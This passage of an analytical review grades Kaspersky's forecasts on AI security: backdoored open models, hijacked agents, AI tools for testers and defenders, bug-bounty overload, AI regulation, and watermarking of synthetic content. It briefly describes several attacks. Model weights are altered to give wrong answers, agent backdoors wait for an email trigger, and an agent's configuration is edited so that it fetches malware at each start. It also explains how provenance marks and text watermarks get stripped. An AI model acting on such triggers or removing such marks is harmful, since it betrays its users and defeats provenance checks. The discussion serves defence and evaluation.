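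The verdict is fair, but it rests on what investigators noticed. A good backdoor stays inactive until a particular input triggers it, and Kaspersky had said that such changes would be difficult to detect. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that no group tried. A simpler explanation for the absence is that attackers had easier options. A malicious code package can steal passwords as soon as a developer installs it, while an altered model is useful only if the right victim adopts it and uses it for something important.

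In the same document, Kucherin applied the idea to agents instead of models. Some companies give agents broad or even full access to their systems. An intruder who has already broken in could change an agent's instructions or settings so that it downloads malicious software every time it starts. Security specialists call it persistence when an intruder keeps access after a restart or a clean-up. The reasoning is sounder than in the forecast for 2025, because the attacker only needs to edit a configuration file. The Binance theft was similar but doesn't confirm the forecast, because the attackers used the AI tool to reach other machines, not to keep access to one.

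Kaspersky's supply chain predictions for 2027 cover both open models and agents. According to LiveNews.co.nz, the company expects researchers to find open models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) someone has altered so that the models quietly give wrong answers. It also expects agents to carry backdoors that wait for a trigger, such as a specific phrase in an incoming email. The forecast about agents has more evidence behind it, because researchers found hundreds of malicious "skills", or add-ons, in a marketplace for agents during 2026.

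The prediction about models is easier to fulfil than the earlier one. It doesn't require an APT group or a popular model, so a single malicious upload with few users might be enough. If Kaspersky grades it "fulfilled" a year from now, it would be worth checking whether the altered model did any harm.

### AI assistants for testers and defenders

Kaspersky was too cautious about tools for its own profession. In 2023 it dismissed as a fantasy a red-teaming assistant that would read the output of earlier commands, suggest the next one and run it if the tester approved. Such an assistant might also partly automate movement between machines in a network. By late 2026, the models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were completing entire simulated intrusions without human approval.

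Progress was also fast in finding and repairing flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an AI Cyber Challenge in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The systems analysed source code and did not attack a live network, so their job differed from the one Kaspersky described. But the results showed, a year after the period the prediction covered, that an automated tool could do a substantial part of a security specialist's work.

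Kaspersky also anticipated that such tools could be misused, and wrote that preventing this while keeping them available to defenders might require "regulation, exclusivity or dedicated defense solutions". Anthropic chose exclusivity in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders need to find flaws more than to exploit them, so the benefit to them may have been smaller than the publicity implied. The exclusivity lasted only until June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

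Kaspersky's forecasts for 2026 covered security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. It predicted that agents would be able to scan infrastructure continuously, identify vulnerabilities and gather background for investigations, leaving specialists to make decisions. The Hugging Face incident is one good example. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and says they were already using open-source models to reconstruct it when OpenAI got in touch.

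Hugging Face is an AI company, however, and its security team is unlikely to be typical. Kaspersky predicted what agents "will be able to" do, so one good case is enough to support the forecast. It didn't predict how many ordinary security teams would rely on agents. The 2027 edition adds little, predicting that automation will handle most routine tasks while experts deal with unusual cases and failed tools.

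### Staff rules and training

Kaspersky's fourth prediction for 2024 covered private models, staff training and stricter AI policies, but its wording was so loose that almost any outcome would have fitted it. In a later Kaspersky survey of companies, Gibson reports, 74% acknowledged the security risks of AI but thought that responsible employee behaviour could significantly reduce them. Only 7% saw the risks as systemic and impossible to address through staff training alone. Kaspersky presents these results as a sign that firms don't understand the danger.

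The two answers are less opposed than Kaspersky suggests. The Binance attackers got in because an engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer, which training might have prevented. Training would not have helped the Copilot user in the EchoLeak attack, who did nothing wrong. A company could sensibly believe both that careful staff greatly reduce the risk and that the remaining risk depends on system design.

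### The 2027 forecasts on bug reports and unreviewed code

Several of Kaspersky's AI predictions for 2027 concern a shortage of human attention. Kaspersky expects AI to keep finding flaws in decades-old code, including the most mature open-source projects, and code written by LLMs to add new ones. It says most of the flaws AI has found carry little or no risk of being exploited. People still have to work out which ones matter, and Kaspersky expects false reports and demonstrations that don't work to make this harder.

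The effect is clearest in bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. An LLM can write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw in minutes, while the recipient may need hours to disprove it. Kaspersky predicts that software makers will tighten their submission requirements, cut standard payments and reserve large rewards for closed programmes, and that some smaller programmes may shut down.

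Much of this had begun before the forecast appeared on 30 November. The makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty on 31 January 2026, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026). The programme had run since April 2019 and had paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share of valid reports fell from over 15% to under 5%, which roughly tripled the number of reports reviewers had to read for each real flaw, from about seven to about twenty. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, blamed not only AI but also a general decline in quality and bad behaviour by some researchers.

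On 1 October Google paused new reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software. It still accepts reports of supply chain attacks, and has promised to announce in the first quarter of 2027 what will happen to the paused part. The Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty already limits how many reports a researcher may submit, based on the quality of earlier ones. Kaspersky's predictions of closures and stricter rules therefore extend a trend that was visible when it made them. Its predictions of lower standard payments and a move to closed programmes go further and will be a better test of its forecasting.

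SecurityLab notes that attackers sometimes attach malicious programs to descriptions of invented flaws and present the programs as tools for checking whether a system is vulnerable. Security staff are the most likely to run such a program, and their computers often have wide access.

Almost anyone can now build a small application with an LLM and connect it to a company's systems. Kaspersky argues that the same imbalance will put much of this code into use unchecked, because generating it takes minutes and reviewing it may take days. Kaspersky had warned in 2023 that coding assistants could introduce flaws that programmers would overlook because they trusted the tool. The newer forecast also covers employees who could not judge the code even if they read it.

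The prediction is plausible but hard to check, because security departments often don't know that these applications exist, and surveys will miss undeclared ones. The most reliable evidence would come from breaches that investigators trace to one of these applications.

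## Forecasts about AI regulation and the labelling of AI content

The last four of Kaspersky's predictions for 2024 were about rules for AI. Kaspersky expected the number of rules to "rise steadily", with African and Asian countries joining in, and expected the rules to diverge between countries. It also expected companies to play "a crucial role" in writing them, and more laws and platform policies to require a mark on synthetic content. Most of this happened, some of it within the year. Kaspersky's explanation of why rules would diverge has held up less well.

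### Two camps and no third way

Kaspersky divided the AI rules of 2023 into two approaches. The "restrictive" approach, taken by the EU and followed by Brazil, bans the most dangerous uses of AI and penalises offenders. The "enabling" approach favours non-binding guidelines. Kaspersky named no examples of the enabling approach, though Japan, which then relied on voluntary guidance, would have fitted. It expected competition between the two approaches to intensify and found it "difficult to imagine" a "third way" that would suit everyone.

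Kaspersky forecast that AI regulation would fragment because it expected rising geopolitical tension to damage talks between governments and defeat any attempt to harmonise the rules. It made this forecast even though experts wanted common rules and the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks, in November 2023.

### More rules, mostly outside Africa

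On a plain count of new measures, Kaspersky was right about 2024, and the number has kept growing.

| Place | During 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act entered into force on 1 August | Marking duties began in August 2026; lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules |
| African Union | Ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in July | The strategy's five-year plan began in 2025 |
| South Korea | National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December | The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 |
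| Japan | No AI law | Parliament passed one in May 2025 |
| Brazil | Senate passed an AI bill on 10 December | Bill still before the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026 |
| China | Regulator published draft labelling rules in September | Rules took effect on 1 September 2025 |

Little of this was hard to foresee. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, three days before Kaspersky announced its report. The report also mentioned that the African Union's strategy was due for adoption in 2024. That strategy advises governments and puts no duties on companies, so it counts towards the forecast only because Kaspersky referred to "initiatives". The forecast did better on Asia, where South Korea passed a binding law on 26 December 2024.

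Brazil has been slow to follow the EU. The Chamber's president and the rapporteur of its AI bill had agreed on a vote for 27 May 2026, but political deadlock, disputed clauses and the election calendar delayed it repeatedly, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). By October the bill had 37 attached proposals, as Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported. It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, write that any technology regulation will be extremely hard to pass once a new Congress sits in February 2027. Meanwhile, Brazil's sector regulators have begun to write their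 own rules. The Federal Council of Medicine, for example, has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

### Have the rules drifted apart?

Fragmentation can mean more sets of rules or greater differences between them. There are clearly more sets of rules now, but it is harder to judge whether they differ more, because the EU has relaxed its timetable while the US has begun to intervene more forcefully.

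In June 2026 EU lawmakers delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stated aim is to make Europe more competitive. But the amended law also adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

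The US moved the other way in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that Kaspersky had cited. A new order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Kaspersky's distinction between binding and non-binding rules doesn't fit this well, because the framework is officially voluntary but the government has still kept models off the market.

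South Korea's AI Basic Act is the best candidate for the third way, since it both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and lending, must manage the risks. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Japan's law has no fines. It calls for companies to cooperate and lets the government investigate abuses and give advice, so it is closer to the enabling approach written into a statute.

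Kaspersky's claim holds as worded, since no law will ever "suit all interested parties". But the Korean Act counts against the reasoning that the two approaches differed too deeply to combine. The Act is consistent with the forecast of fragmentation, because a compromise that only one country adopts gives international companies one more set of rules to follow.

The evidence for Kaspersky's geopolitical explanation is mixed. Governments continued to discuss AI with each other in 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March and a Chinese one in July, both without a vote, and the EU, the UK and the US signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI in September. These texts are general enough to leave most national differences in place. The US and the UK refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which fits the forecast better. Senado Notícias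 reported that Trump and Xi Jinping ruled out regulating AI when they met in September 2026, although Axios reported that the US had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

Domestic politics explains the differences between countries' AI laws at least as much as tension between governments does. Brazil's bill stalled because of elections and disputed clauses, and the EU delayed its own rules to help its economy. Governments on good terms might also have ended up with different AI laws.

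### How a mark works, and how it disappears

Kaspersky titled its ninth prediction "Watermarks", but the text covered any way to "flag or otherwise identify" synthetic content. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from labelling, which adds a notice that people can see. Marking usually uses signed provenance data or a watermark.

A visible label is a caption or icon on or beside an AI-generated picture. People can read it without special software, but they can also crop it out or repost the picture without the caption.

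Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file. The generator notes in the record that AI made the picture, computes a short code from the picture's contents and signs the record with a secret key. A checking program recomputes the code and tests the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the picture. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and metadata can also vanish when honest users copy, reformat or re-upload a file, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq.

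A watermark is embedded in the picture itself. The generator changes many pixels in a secret pattern, by amounts too small to see, and a detector programmed with the pattern searches for it. The mark should survive compression and resizing, but heavy editing or redrawing by another AI model may destroy it.

Text is harder to watermark, because the mark has to go into the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in January 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary differently before each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured part. If that part is always half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the split will choose from it about half the time, so a 200-word text should contain around 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. If the detector counts 140, the surplus is more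 than five standard deviations, and chance would produce it less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-word message, a share at least as high (14 or more favoured words) occurs by chance about 6% of the time. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable mark, and in a long text each reworded sentence removes some of the surplus.

Providers can also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produced and later compare a suspicious text with those records. All these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually turn off the marking, so a missing mark does not show that a picture is real.

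### The duty to mark content

The labelling prediction came true in 2024 if measured by laws passed. The EU Act requires providers to mark generated content, South Korea's Act has a similar duty, and California passed a law in September 2024 that requires large providers to embed hidden marks and offer a free detection tool. None of these duties applied before 2026. Kaspersky had also expected developers to contribute, and Google released its SynthID text watermark as open source in October 2024. China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, so the prediction extended an existing trend.

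China's newer rules, in force since September 2025, require both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they find only the uploader's declaration, they say that the content may be AI-generated, and if they find only other traces of AI, they say that this is suspected. Users may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The graded warnings are a sensible way to handle lost metadata, though they rely on detectors when both the metadata and the declaration are missing.

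The EU's labelling duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Providers must embed machine-readable marks. Organisations that use the systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, a deadline that has passed, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Providers that omit the marks can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to 金融界's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's material are exempt.

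The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to comply. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it generally asks for several layers of marking because no single technique is enough. The Act requires marking solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and IPTC, the news media's technical standards body, writes that no current solution is all four. Interoperability is the most obvious gap, since a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this.

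### Where companies shaped the rules

The code also bears on Kaspersky's prediction about private companies. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments helped to develop the code, but taking part doesn't show that companies influenced the result. The technical requirements are better evidence of their influence. The code specifies digitally signed metadata without naming a product, and according to IPTC, only one technology, C2PA, meets the description. A coalition whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft had already written that standard, so companies that sign the code are in effect agreeing to use the industry's own specification.

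The clearest case of a company influencing AI regulation in the forecast year is SB 1047, a Californian safety bill. In August 2024 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several changes proposed by Anthropic and publicly acknowledged doing so. The amendments included removing a planned new regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

### The universal deepfake checker

Kaspersky's one clear miss in this area was in a different report, *Consumer cyberthreats*, which suggested that a major deepfake incident "could stimulate" the development of a simple tool for anyone to verify any image, video or recording. A year later, Kaspersky wrote that the forecast "remained unfulfilled". This was harsher than necessary, because a forecast that something "could" happen can't strictly fail. Kaspersky added that TikTok and Instagram had told creators to label AI content, but that such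 labels worked only if users were honest and knew about the rule.

Such a tool would have to judge unmarked content, and when fakes are rare, most of even a good detector's warnings can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both real and fake clips would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real clips. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, about 16%, would be correct. A newsroom could check each warning by hand, but Kaspersky imagined a tool for ordinary users, most of whom would have to trust its answer.

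By January 2026 Kaspersky had lowered its expectations. It wrote that there were still no unified criteria for identifying synthetic content and that labels were easy to remove, especially with open-source models. It predicted only that new technical and regulatory initiatives were "likely to emerge". The EU's code appeared in June, but work on it had begun the previous September, before Kaspersky made this forecast. A slightly older edition of the Bulletin, announced in December (Kaspersky, 2025), made the more original forecast that entertainment companies would create jobs for people who check how AI tools are trained and used, much as film sets had hired COVID-compliance managers.

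### Which predictions could have failed

The prediction about private companies could hardly have failed, because there is no clear point at which their part would stop being important. It was also already true. In June 2023, Time magazine had reported that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act and that lawmakers adopted some of the changes it wanted.

The forecast of more rules could have failed only if governments had abandoned several projects at once. The labelling forecast was slightly riskier because the EU Act still needed its final votes when Kaspersky published, although a political deal was in place. On fragmentation, Kaspersky stated in the heading that it "will grow" but in the text said only that the risk "is real", and offered no measure of either. It could have counted, for instance, how many of the twenty largest economies had adopted binding AI laws modelled on the EU's.

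Kaspersky seems to have lost interest in forecasting AI regulation and labelling. None of the seven trends for 2027 that Gibson lists concerns either, although Kaspersky published them in the same week that the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content began to apply to older systems.

The remark about a third way was the riskiest, and only the phrase about suiting all parties kept it from being proved wrong. On 26 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed a single law that both promoted the country's AI industry and threatened it with fines. That would have disproved a forecast that no country would pass such a law that year.
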